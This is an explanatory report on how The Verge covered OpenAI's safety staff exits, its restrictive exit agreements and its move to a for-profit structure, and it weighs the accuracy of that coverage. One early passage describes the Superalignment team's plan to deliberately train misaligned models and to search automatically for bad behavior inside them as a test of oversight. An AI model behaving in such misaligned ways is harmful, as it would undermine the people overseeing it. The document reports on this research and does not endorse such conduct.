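# The Verge's coverage of OpenAI's safety staff exits and restructuring, 2024–2026

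## OpenAI's structure, its safety teams and The Verge's ties to the company

The Verge is an American technology news site. Since May 2024 it has covered a long run of departures from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Researchers who worked on the safety of future AI systems left first, followed by policy staff and senior executives. Over the same period, OpenAI moved from an unusual legal structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business, toward a more conventional one. The Verge's parent company signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in the same month as the first of these resignations.

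### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without having to earn a financial return. The company calls its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

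Training ever larger models cost more than donors were likely to give, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. This "capped-profit" company limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later.

The nonprofit kept control through its board of directors. Because the nonprofit owned the entity that managed the capped-profit company, its directors could hire and fire the chief executive. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to the investors, and most of them could hold no financial stake in the business. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Microsoft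 had no seat on the board. This arrangement stayed broadly the same until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. About two days later, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever wrote publicly that he "deeply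 regretted" his part. Within five days of the firing, Altman had an agreement to return. Murati went back to her old job, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but the threat of losing nearly the whole staff left them little practical ability to use it.

### The Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

Four months before the firing, on July 5, 2023, OpenAI had announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods depend on people judging a model's output, and that people will not be able to reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves. It thought such systems could arrive within the decade and could lead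 to human extinction. The team was to solve the core technical problem in four years.

The team planned to have machines do most of the research. It would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at great scale to work on aligning more powerful systems. To do this, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them. The plan depended on a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

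OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power was more loosely worded than it appears. The 20% applied to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would stay fixed and shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more chips. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, calling the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expecting other teams to contribute. It also gave no schedule. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

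Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, however the share was calculated. The team drew on the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between reviews. Five of the six said the shortage grew worse after the November 2023 crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. The sixth said the shortage had been there from the start. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

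Their account is strong evidence that the team was short of computing power, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise in the strict sense, because on the last of the three readings most of that power was not due until 2026 or 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and before most of the power would have been due on that reading.

Superalignment was only one part of OpenAI's safety work. Other staff dealt with the risks of current models, such as misuse and disinformation. The Verge later mentioned two more teams. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and Mission Alignment was meant to keep the company's work true to its stated mission.

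### The Verge's formats and reporters

Vox Media, a New York publisher, launched The Verge in 2011. Nilay Patel is the site's editor-in-chief. The Verge publishes reported articles, in which its journalists interview people, obtain documents or analyze an event at length. It also publishes many quick posts, which run a few sentences and often point to another outlet's work. The quick posts took their present form in a September 2022 redesign, which put a running feed named Storystream on the homepage. Patel told Axios at the time that the site's real competition was Twitter rather than Wired. According to Axios' *The Verge goes after Twitter with new redesign* (2022), one purpose of the feed was to build readers' trust by highlighting other outlets' original reporting.

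A reader who counts every item on The Verge's *OpenAI* topic page as a Verge report would badly overestimate how much the site uncovered itself. As the page stood in March 2026, most entries were quick posts, and many carried the label "External Link" or "Quote." Emma Roth's quick post about trouble in OpenAI's Stargate data center partnership, for example, relayed reporting by The Information, which she credited. Other quick posts pass on a company announcement or a post on X. A few contain material of more lasting interest, such as Hayden Field's post on a November 2015 exchange in which Altman proposed naming the future OpenAI after Alan Turing and Musk worried that the association would sound like replacing humans.

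Patel also hosts Decoder, an interview podcast about how companies are organized and make decisions. The interviews are long enough for executives to explain themselves in detail and for Patel to press them.

Four reporters wrote much of The Verge's coverage of OpenAI's departures and restructuring. According to The Verge's announcement, Kylie Robison came from Fortune, where she had written a cover story on OpenAI, and started as senior AI reporter on May 6, 2024. Sutskever's resignation became public eight days later. She left for Wired the following spring. *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent* (Roush, 2025) carried Wired's announcement on April 21, 2025.

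The Verge then hired Hayden Field from CNBC as senior AI reporter, starting June 2, 2025 (The Verge, 2025). Her Verge author page, *Hayden Field*, lists Altman's firing and employee concerns inside the big AI companies among the subjects she had covered at CNBC.

Alex Heath joined The Verge in 2021, became deputy editor and wrote Command Line, a newsletter about the inner workings of the tech industry. His old author page, The Verge's *Alex Heath*, credits him with being at the forefront of the story of "the failed boardroom coup at OpenAI." Firing the chief executive was within the OpenAI board's ordinary powers, so "coup" is a loaded word for The Verge to have used, because it suggests that the directors seized power that was not theirs.

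Heath left the staff in September 2025 to start his own publication, Sources, but remained a contributor (Roush, 2025, *Heath departs The Verge, to launch podcast, publication*). The Verge continued to share his reporting in quick posts. In March 2026, for example, Jay Peters relayed what an OpenAI spokesperson had told "former Verge staffer Alex Heath" about a delayed ChatGPT feature. Heath has since become a partner at the venture capital firm Sound Ventures. He told Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, that he was giving up capital-J journalism but would keep Sources going.

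Elizabeth Lopatto, a senior reporter, covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Her author page, *Elizabeth Lopatto*, includes quick posts on the questioning of an expert witness, written in a much more sardonic tone than a wire service would allow.

### Vox Media's agreement with OpenAI

On May 29, 2024, Vox Media and The Atlantic each announced a partnership with OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) first reported the deals. Under the multi-year agreements, OpenAI may train its models on the publishers' archives and use their current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with a citation and a link. In return, Vox Media can build on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) mentions using it in Forte, Vox Media's data platform for targeting advertisements, and in a gift-finding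 tool for The Strategist, Vox Media's shopping site.

Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, and OpenAI did not disclose the price of their content deal. The Verge covered the deal in *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI* and asked Vox Media spokesperson Lauren Starke for the terms, but she declined to give them. The article cited estimates of $250 million over five years for News Corp's agreement and $5 million to $10 million for the Financial Times's. These estimates vary too widely to indicate much about what Vox Media received.

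The Vox Media Union, which represents journalists at The Verge and other titles, objected that management had told its members about the completed agreement "without warning," and feared that the partnership would harm them. Creative Collaboration's *Journalists “deeply troubled” by OpenAI’s content deals with Vox, The Atlantic* (2024), a copy of an Ars Technica report, reproduces the union's statement. A separate union at New York Magazine, then also a Vox Media title, had sent the company proposals on the use of AI in March. The New York Magazine Union (2024) wrote that management had responded with "excuses and delays" for more than two months while making this deal.

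AI remained an issue in the Vox Media Union's own contract negotiations. TheWrap reported in *Vox Media Union Pledges to Strike Without New Deal Addressing AI* that 95% of bargaining members had backed a strike pledge over pay and protection from replacement by AI. Their parent union, WGA East (2025), announced that members had ratified a new three-year contract in June 2025.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the general news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. Vox is easily confused with Vox Media, the company that owned both Vox and The Verge. The Verge had its own editor-in-chief and newsroom, and did not break the story.

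Vox Media announced its agreement less than two weeks after Piper's first story. Piper wrote on X that she was "very frustrated" that the company had not consulted its writers. She added that Vox's editor in chief had assured her in writing that the site wanted more such coverage and would never interfere with it, and that she would quit if that proved false. Her statement is good evidence about Vox, which was publishing the reporting most damaging to OpenAI, but only indirect evidence about The Verge, whose editors had given her no promise.

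A writer at the independent games and culture site Aftermath argued in *Media Companies Like Vox Are Feeding Their Journalists’ Work* that readers could no longer trust The Verge to report critically on AI once OpenAI had paid its owner. He granted that people at The Verge do great work, but said readers would suspect the money of influencing coverage whether or not it did. He also complained that The Verge's article on the deal read as though it were about some other outlet.

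That last complaint is only partly fair. The article identifies Vox Media as The Verge's parent company in its opening paragraph, and its subheading describes OpenAI as trying to "lock down training data — and avoid lawsuits," which differs from how Vox Media's press release described the deal. But the article has no comment from anyone on The Verge's staff and does not discuss what the agreement might mean for the site's coverage of OpenAI. The only way to test the broader charge that the money would soften the reporting is to examine the stories The Verge published afterward.

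The Verge discloses less in its quick posts. Its OpenAI topic page from March 2026 shows more than two dozen items, several of them about resignations or internal changes at the company, and none of the quick posts mentions the agreement. The 2024 announcement gave no end date, and a multi-year deal may well still have been in effect.

The Verge's ownership changed in 2026, when two buyers split Vox Media between them. In May, James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, agreed to buy Vox, New York Magazine and the podcast network for more than $300 million, according to people familiar with the deal. Fortune (2026) listed The Verge among the titles not included. On June 18, Penske Media, which publishes Variety and Rolling Stone and was already Vox Media's largest shareholder, announced that it was buying The Verge and several other titles. Knapp (2026) described the acquisition as complete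 in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*, but Penske Media wrote that it had "agreed to acquire" the titles. Penske placed them in a new subsidiary, PMX, in which Vox Media's former shareholders keep a minority stake.

Lupa Systems closed its own purchase in July and kept the name Vox Media for the part it bought (Lupa Systems, 2026). The Vox Media of late 2026 is therefore a different company from the one that signed with OpenAI, and it does not include The Verge. Of the two products singled out in the 2024 agreement, Forte went to Penske, and The Strategist, which belongs to New York Magazine, went to Lupa. Penske's announcement does not mention OpenAI, so it does not settle whether the agreement still covers The Verge's articles.

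## Resignations and the dispute over exit agreements, May to December 2024

### Sutskever, Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, a day after the company unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. He made no complaint, writing on X that he was excited about a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. He also wrote, as Fortune (2024) reported, that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial." Altman called the departure "very sad to me" and named Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, as chief scientist.

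The Verge's *OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever is officially leaving* included Altman's full message and a good deal of speculation. In the subheading, The Verge asked who had not seen this coming "after he tried to get Sam Altman fired." It also wondered whether Sutskever knew something the public did not, and wrote that he "seems to have represented a rift" that had been growing inside the company. His vote to remove Altman in November 2023 is fair evidence of a rift at that time, but he had since reversed his position, and the article had no information about what he thought of OpenAI's safety work by May 2024.

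The Verge added its own reporting to the same article in an update that evening. It wrote that it had confirmed the resignation of Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team, and that co-founder John Schulman would take over his responsibilities.

Leike's first public message was only "I resigned." On May 17, he explained why in a series of posts. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products," that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of its models on society. No other senior person who left in 2024 tied the decision so plainly to safety. Altman agreed on X that OpenAI had "a lot more to do."

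The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* quoted Leike's posts at length, without a response from OpenAI. It credited Wired with the news that the company had disbanded the Superalignment team, while Bloomberg, whose report Fortune relayed, described OpenAI as folding the group into its wider research. The Verge wrote of a "growing rift" and an "increasing tension," this time with better grounds, since a departing team leader had described the disagreement himself. That was still one man's account, though Kahn's six anonymous sources later supported the part about computing power. Five days after Leike's posts, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced that she had also quit. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that she shared Leike's concerns and had others about decision-making, accountability and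 the enforcement of policies.

Sutskever and Leike resigned before OpenAI disbanded the team, but two later Verge articles got the order wrong. In June, the site wrote that several researchers had resigned after the company disbanded the team, and in July that Leike had resigned shortly after the company dissolved it. The mistake suggests that Leike quit because OpenAI closed his team, when his stated reason was a longer disagreement about priorities.

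On May 28, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to do similar research. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* called Anthropic a "plausible destination" for Sutskever as well, since he had not indicated his next move. But Sutskever had already said he was leaving for a personal project, in a statement The Verge had quoted two weeks earlier. In June he founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

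### How the exit agreements worked

On the day Leike explained his resignation, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) offered a reason why so few former employees said anything. Piper had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. Over the following days, sources leaked hundreds of pages of documents to her, and her second Vox story, on May 22, explained how they related to each other.

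OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that vested over time. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. Most employees had assumed that vested units were theirs to keep.

A release of claims usually means giving up the right to sue. OpenAI's version also included a nondisparagement clause, which barred the signer for life from criticizing the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces another clause, in which the signer promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever." According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. In return, the signer received nothing except the right to keep equity already earned.

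The arrangement was hard to discover because anyone who had signed could not warn others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, declined to sign. He said publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum.

OpenAI pressed departing employees to decide much faster than the 60 days allowed. Vox reviewed two cases in which the paperwork expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another asked for two weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

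One former employee refused the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units, but its new documents stated that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because OpenAI was private, these occasional sales were the main way to turn its equity into cash. The incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part.

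Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a former engineer has 10,000 vested units and has refused to sign the exit agreement. OpenAI arranges a tender offer in which each holder may sell up to 2,500 units at $200 each, but excludes her. A colleague with the same holding, who signed, sells 2,500 units for $500,000. A year later OpenAI arranges another sale with the same limit at $300 a unit, again without her, and the colleague receives a further $750,000. OpenAI has not canceled any of the engineer's units, which are now worth $3 million on paper, but she has received no money and has no public market in which to sell them.

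OpenAI's first assurances did not settle the matter, because they did not cover anyone the company might exclude from selling for refusing to sign. When Vox asked whether the company had used or would use this tactic, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work." Piper documented a threat to exclude people but no case in which OpenAI had done so.

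### Altman's denial and the release of former staff

After Piper's first story, an OpenAI spokesperson told her the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. Piper asked whether it was, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On Saturday, May 18, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity and repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

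Four days later, Vox published documents that made both accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which included several ways to take back or freeze equity, on April 10, 2023. All three signatures on the signature page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave the recipient 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units." Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the nondisparagement clause.

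Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he read each clause, and chief executives do sign long documents prepared by their lawyers. Vox wrote only that the documents "complicate" the leaders' claims. Gizmodo wrote that they "suggest Altman did know," which is more than a signature can establish. Kwon's position was arguably weaker than Altman's, because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence. OpenAI did not answer Piper's question about whether Altman's statement contradicted his signature.

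In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. By then, Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI backed down on May 23, 2024, six days after the first story. It wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," meaning the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.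 Hayden Field, then at CNBC, also obtained the memo.

OpenAI's promise did not address tender offers, although Piper had asked the company to commit to not excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticizing it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* introduced a public spreadsheet of former employees to find out who was still bound.

### The "right to warn" letter and The Verge's summer coverage

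The Verge did not obtain the memo. Its coverage touched on the exit agreements indirectly on June 4, 2024, when 13 people from the AI industry published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements silenced them. They said whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws cover illegal conduct, and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated.

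The signers asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. The second was to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The third was to let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signers accepted that employees should try a proper anonymous process first once one existed.

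The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* summarized most of this fairly, though it left out the last concession. It also wrongly described all 13 signers as former OpenAI employees. The signature list has seven former OpenAI employees, four who still worked there and signed anonymously, and two signers from Google DeepMind, one current and one former. Time reported the breakdown correctly. The error hid perhaps the most newsworthy fact about the letter, that people inside OpenAI had put their jobs at some risk to sign it.

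The Verge mentioned nondisparagement clauses only as something the signers wanted companies to give up. It did not explain that OpenAI had used them, that Vox had exposed them, or that OpenAI had begun releasing people from them twelve days earlier. Without that background, the demand about vested equity is hard to understand.

Casey Newton made a different complaint in the newsletter Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He wrote that the signers called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. The letter makes a general case and describes no incidents. Its defenders could answer that the agreements it objects to kept the signers from saying more, although OpenAI had by then promised to lift many of the restrictions on criticism.

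In July, Kylie Robison wrote a more opinionated article for The Verge, *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. It took its main facts from The Washington Post, which had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety review of GPT-4o into one week. An anonymous employee told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," but an OpenAI spokesperson told the paper that the launch "didn't cut corners." Robison called OpenAI's safety-related announcements that week "defensive window dressing." Her conclusion depended on the claims against the company being accurate, but the headline omitted that condition.

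Robison also obtained a statement from OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson, who said the company was proud of its track record on safety and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk." A spokesperson gave Fortune nearly the same statement in August when it asked about the loss of safety staff, but neither statement addressed the specific charge.

The Verge's clearest original contribution on the exit agreements was *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024), published on August 8. It covered a letter to Altman that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, had shared exclusively with the site. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked how OpenAI handled whistleblowers, safety reviews and Altman's conflicts of interest, and wanted answers by August 22.

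Their letter describes what had happened since May. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements did not exempt reports of securities violations, required its consent before employees gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. On July 31, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees. That was broader than its May promise, which had left mutual clauses in place. Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the notices and revised documents, which would have shown which description was correct.

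The Verge made one mistake, attributing to the "right to warn" letter a statement that its signers had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly." The statement does not appear in the letter, but it closely matches the reason Kokotajlo gave for quitting.

The dispute also helped persuade lawmakers that existing whistleblower protections had gaps, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with colleagues from both parties.

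### Four exits that did not cite safety

John Schulman, who had taken over Leike's responsibilities in May, announced in early August that he was leaving OpenAI to work on alignment at Anthropic. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote in a message to colleagues, quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024). He added that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. He wanted to return to hands-on technical work. Altman thanked him warmly, and a spokesperson praised his "dedicated efforts in advancing alignment research," according to ARY News.

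People leaving a company have reasons to be polite about it. By August, OpenAI had promised to drop its nondisparagement clauses, but it still controlled its tender offers. Even so, Schulman could have stayed silent on the point, and he chose to make a specific denial. By February 2025 he had already left Anthropic to join Mira Murati's startup (Fortune, 2025).

Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced her departure on September 25, 2024, writing that she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration." Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced theirs the same day. McGrew wrote that it was time for a break. Zoph, who later returned to OpenAI, called his exit a personal decision about the next phase of his career. Altman said that the three had decided independently and amicably, and that he was announcing the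 changes together because of the timing of Murati's decision. He acknowledged that such an abrupt leadership change was not natural.

None of the three cited safety. Their exits came on the day that news broke of a plan to free OpenAI's business from nonprofit control, so it was easy to suspect a connection. Robison soon discussed the exits in an analysis of OpenAI's change from research lab to ordinary tech firm. The analysis describes the company reasonably well, but it explains much less well why the three left.

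### Brundage and the end of AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced on October 23 that he was leaving after six years. In his most quoted sentence, he said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, "and the world is also not ready." He added that he did not think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership," and that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time.

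Robison quoted both parts in The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI*. She left out the end of the passage, where Brundage wrote that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career. So he was more concerned than the quotation might suggest, though he was not accusing OpenAI of falling behind its rivals.

He said he was leaving to be independent, so that he could publish freely and work on problems that affect the whole industry. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much," although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies. He also felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he had to say. OpenAI offered to support his work with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones.

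After reporting the offer and the reasons, The Verge's Robison wrote that the end of Brundage's team "highlights mounting tensions" between OpenAI's mission and its commercial ambitions. She added that the move toward commerce had "long concerned Brundage," citing reservations he expressed when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. That is misleading. The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack by a freelance journalist writing a book on AI, reproduced his 2019 comment, in which he said he had been concerned at first but had "since come around about the idea." He may well have changed his mind again by 2024, but the 2019 comment is not evidence of lasting opposition.

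OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team. Brundage wrote in a message to staff, which The Obsolete Newsletter also reproduced, that the economic researchers who had until recently been on the team had moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Other members joined various teams, and Brundage was handing some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. The changes led Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, to leave. She told colleagues at the end of November that, with Brundage gone and the team disbanded, she thought she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside.

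### Was it an exodus?

The Verge's articles on Sutskever, Leike and Brundage do not use the word "exodus," but Fortune did, most prominently in August. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained. The loss was roughly 47%, so her headline's "nearly half" was accurate. The Obsolete Newsletter later misreported it as "more than half."

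The estimate came from one former employee who had left in April and was critical of the company. Both figures were approximate, and the result depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. But Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, so a large part of the loss is easy to confirm. Those ten alone are well above the six or so people that a group of 30 would lose in a year with 20% annual turnover.

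Kokotajlo thought that people were "sort of individually giving up," though he said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI. Brundage's objection to the publishing limits partly supports this complaint. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought that the field exaggerated the danger, and would presumably have found the departures less alarming.

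After Schulman's exit, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, according to a TechCrunch count cited by Fortune (2024), but those departures were spread over almost nine years. The company's total staff grew from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. "Exodus" is therefore a fair word for what happened to the small group working on AGI safety, but not for OpenAI as a whole.

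## The move toward a for-profit structure, September 2024 to October 2025

### First reports and Altman's possible stake

In mid-September 2024, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company's nonprofit structure would change the next year. Fortune reported this in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024), and The Verge relayed the report. On September 25, the day Murati resigned, The Verge gave more detail in *OpenAI’s for-profit switch could include equity for Sam Altman* (Lawler, 2024), citing Reuters and Bloomberg. Reuters' unnamed sources expected the business to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), with the nonprofit keeping a minority stake but losing control. They also expected Altman to receive equity for the first time, and Bloomberg put his share at about 7%.

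At the $150 billion valuation then under discussion, a 7% stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion. It would also have given Altman a personal interest in the profits that the nonprofit board was supposed to restrain. Reuters also reported that OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on investors' returns, which mattered at least as much to them. Lawler left this out, but Slashdot's *OpenAI To Remove Non-Profit Control and Give Sam Altman Equity* quoted it.

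Altman denied the 7% figure at a staff meeting the next day. He told employees there were no plans for a "giant equity stake" and added, "There are no current plans here," according to CNBC reporting relayed by Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). His wording did not rule out a smaller stake or a later one. He received no equity when OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

By October 2, OpenAI had a financial reason to go through with the change. The Verge's *OpenAI just raised $6.6 billion to build ever-larger AI models* (2024) reported a funding round at a $157 billion valuation and, citing Axios, said investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. An earlier quick post in The Verge's *Openai Archive* (2024) cited a New York Times report that the investment would instead turn into debt. Either way, OpenAI could owe billions of dollars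 that it meant to spend on training models.

### Robison's "research lab" analysis

In *OpenAI was a research lab — now it’s just another tech company*, published at the end of September, Kylie Robison tried to explain how all this was affecting the company. She noted that OpenAI had once capped investors' profits, advised them on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation," and warned that they might never see a return. By September 2024, it was seeking at least $250 million from each new investor, at a valuation of about 37.5 times its reported revenue and with no profit in sight. Robison thought that people investing on those terms would expect a normal return. OpenAI could hardly refuse them because, unlike Google and Meta, it had no established business to pay its bills.

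She then described how investors' demands change a research lab. A lab can work on long timelines, postpone a release and be more conservative about safety, but a company pursuing revenue has to release products, and researchers who joined to do science end up building them. Robison concluded that OpenAI was becoming a conventional tech company under one powerful executive, which was "exactly the structure it was built to avoid."

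Most of Robison's evidence about safety concerned GPT-4o. She cited The Washington Post's report that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and a Wall Street Journal report that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when the nonprofit still had control and the profit cap was in place. If the company rushed that launch, the old structure did not stop it. That supports Robison's view that commercial pressure had already changed OpenAI, but makes it harder to argue that the conversion itself would be the cause of weaker safety.

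In a weaker example, she wrote that OpenAI had launched Advanced Voice Mode "for all users" days before Meta announced something similar. The Verge's own quick post that week described a rollout to paying Plus and Team subscribers. OpenAI had also postponed the feature in June, partly to improve its ability to detect and refuse certain content, which fits poorly with her picture of a company that will not wait.

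Robison inferred most from timing when she discussed the executives who had just left. She noted that the nonprofit would reportedly lose control and that, a few weeks after this news, "Murati and company were out," though the gap was only 12 days counting from the Fortune report. She included Altman's and Murati's statements that the timing was a coincidence, and Murati declined to speak to The Verge. "Whatever the reason," Robison went on, the company had lost almost its entire leadership in a year. The turnover is a fact, but a reader could easily conclude that she had shown the restructuring caused it.

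### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI's board announced the plan on December 27, 2024. In *OpenAI announces plan to transform into a for-profit company*, Roth (2024) reported for The Verge that a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would have its own leaders and staff and would fund charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would no longer oversee the company. To explain the change, the board wrote that investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

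The opponents Roth mentioned were Musk, who had asked a court to stop the conversion, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had asked California's attorney general to block it. Both ran competitors of OpenAI and had commercial reasons to want it slowed down.

Roth's article does not mention Jan Leike or Miles Brundage, two critics with closer knowledge of OpenAI's safety work. *OpenAI's pivot to public benefit model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), from The Decoder, a German AI news site unrelated to The Verge's Decoder podcast, reported their objections. "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI," Leike wrote. He and Brundage complained that the plan replaced the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, with much less ambitious charity. Leike wanted the nonprofit to pay for AI governance, alignment research and work on the effects on jobs.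 He had by then joined Anthropic, so he was hardly neutral. Roth may have published before the two men commented. Still, The Verge had covered both resignations prominently, and their objection concerned the nonprofit's purpose, which her article barely discussed.

### Opposition and the reversal of May 2025

In February 2025, Musk, who had tried to block the restructuring, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, but it still made the restructuring harder. Because the nonprofit was entitled to fair value for whatever it gave up, the company now had to explain to regulators why control of OpenAI should be worth less than a rival had publicly offered.

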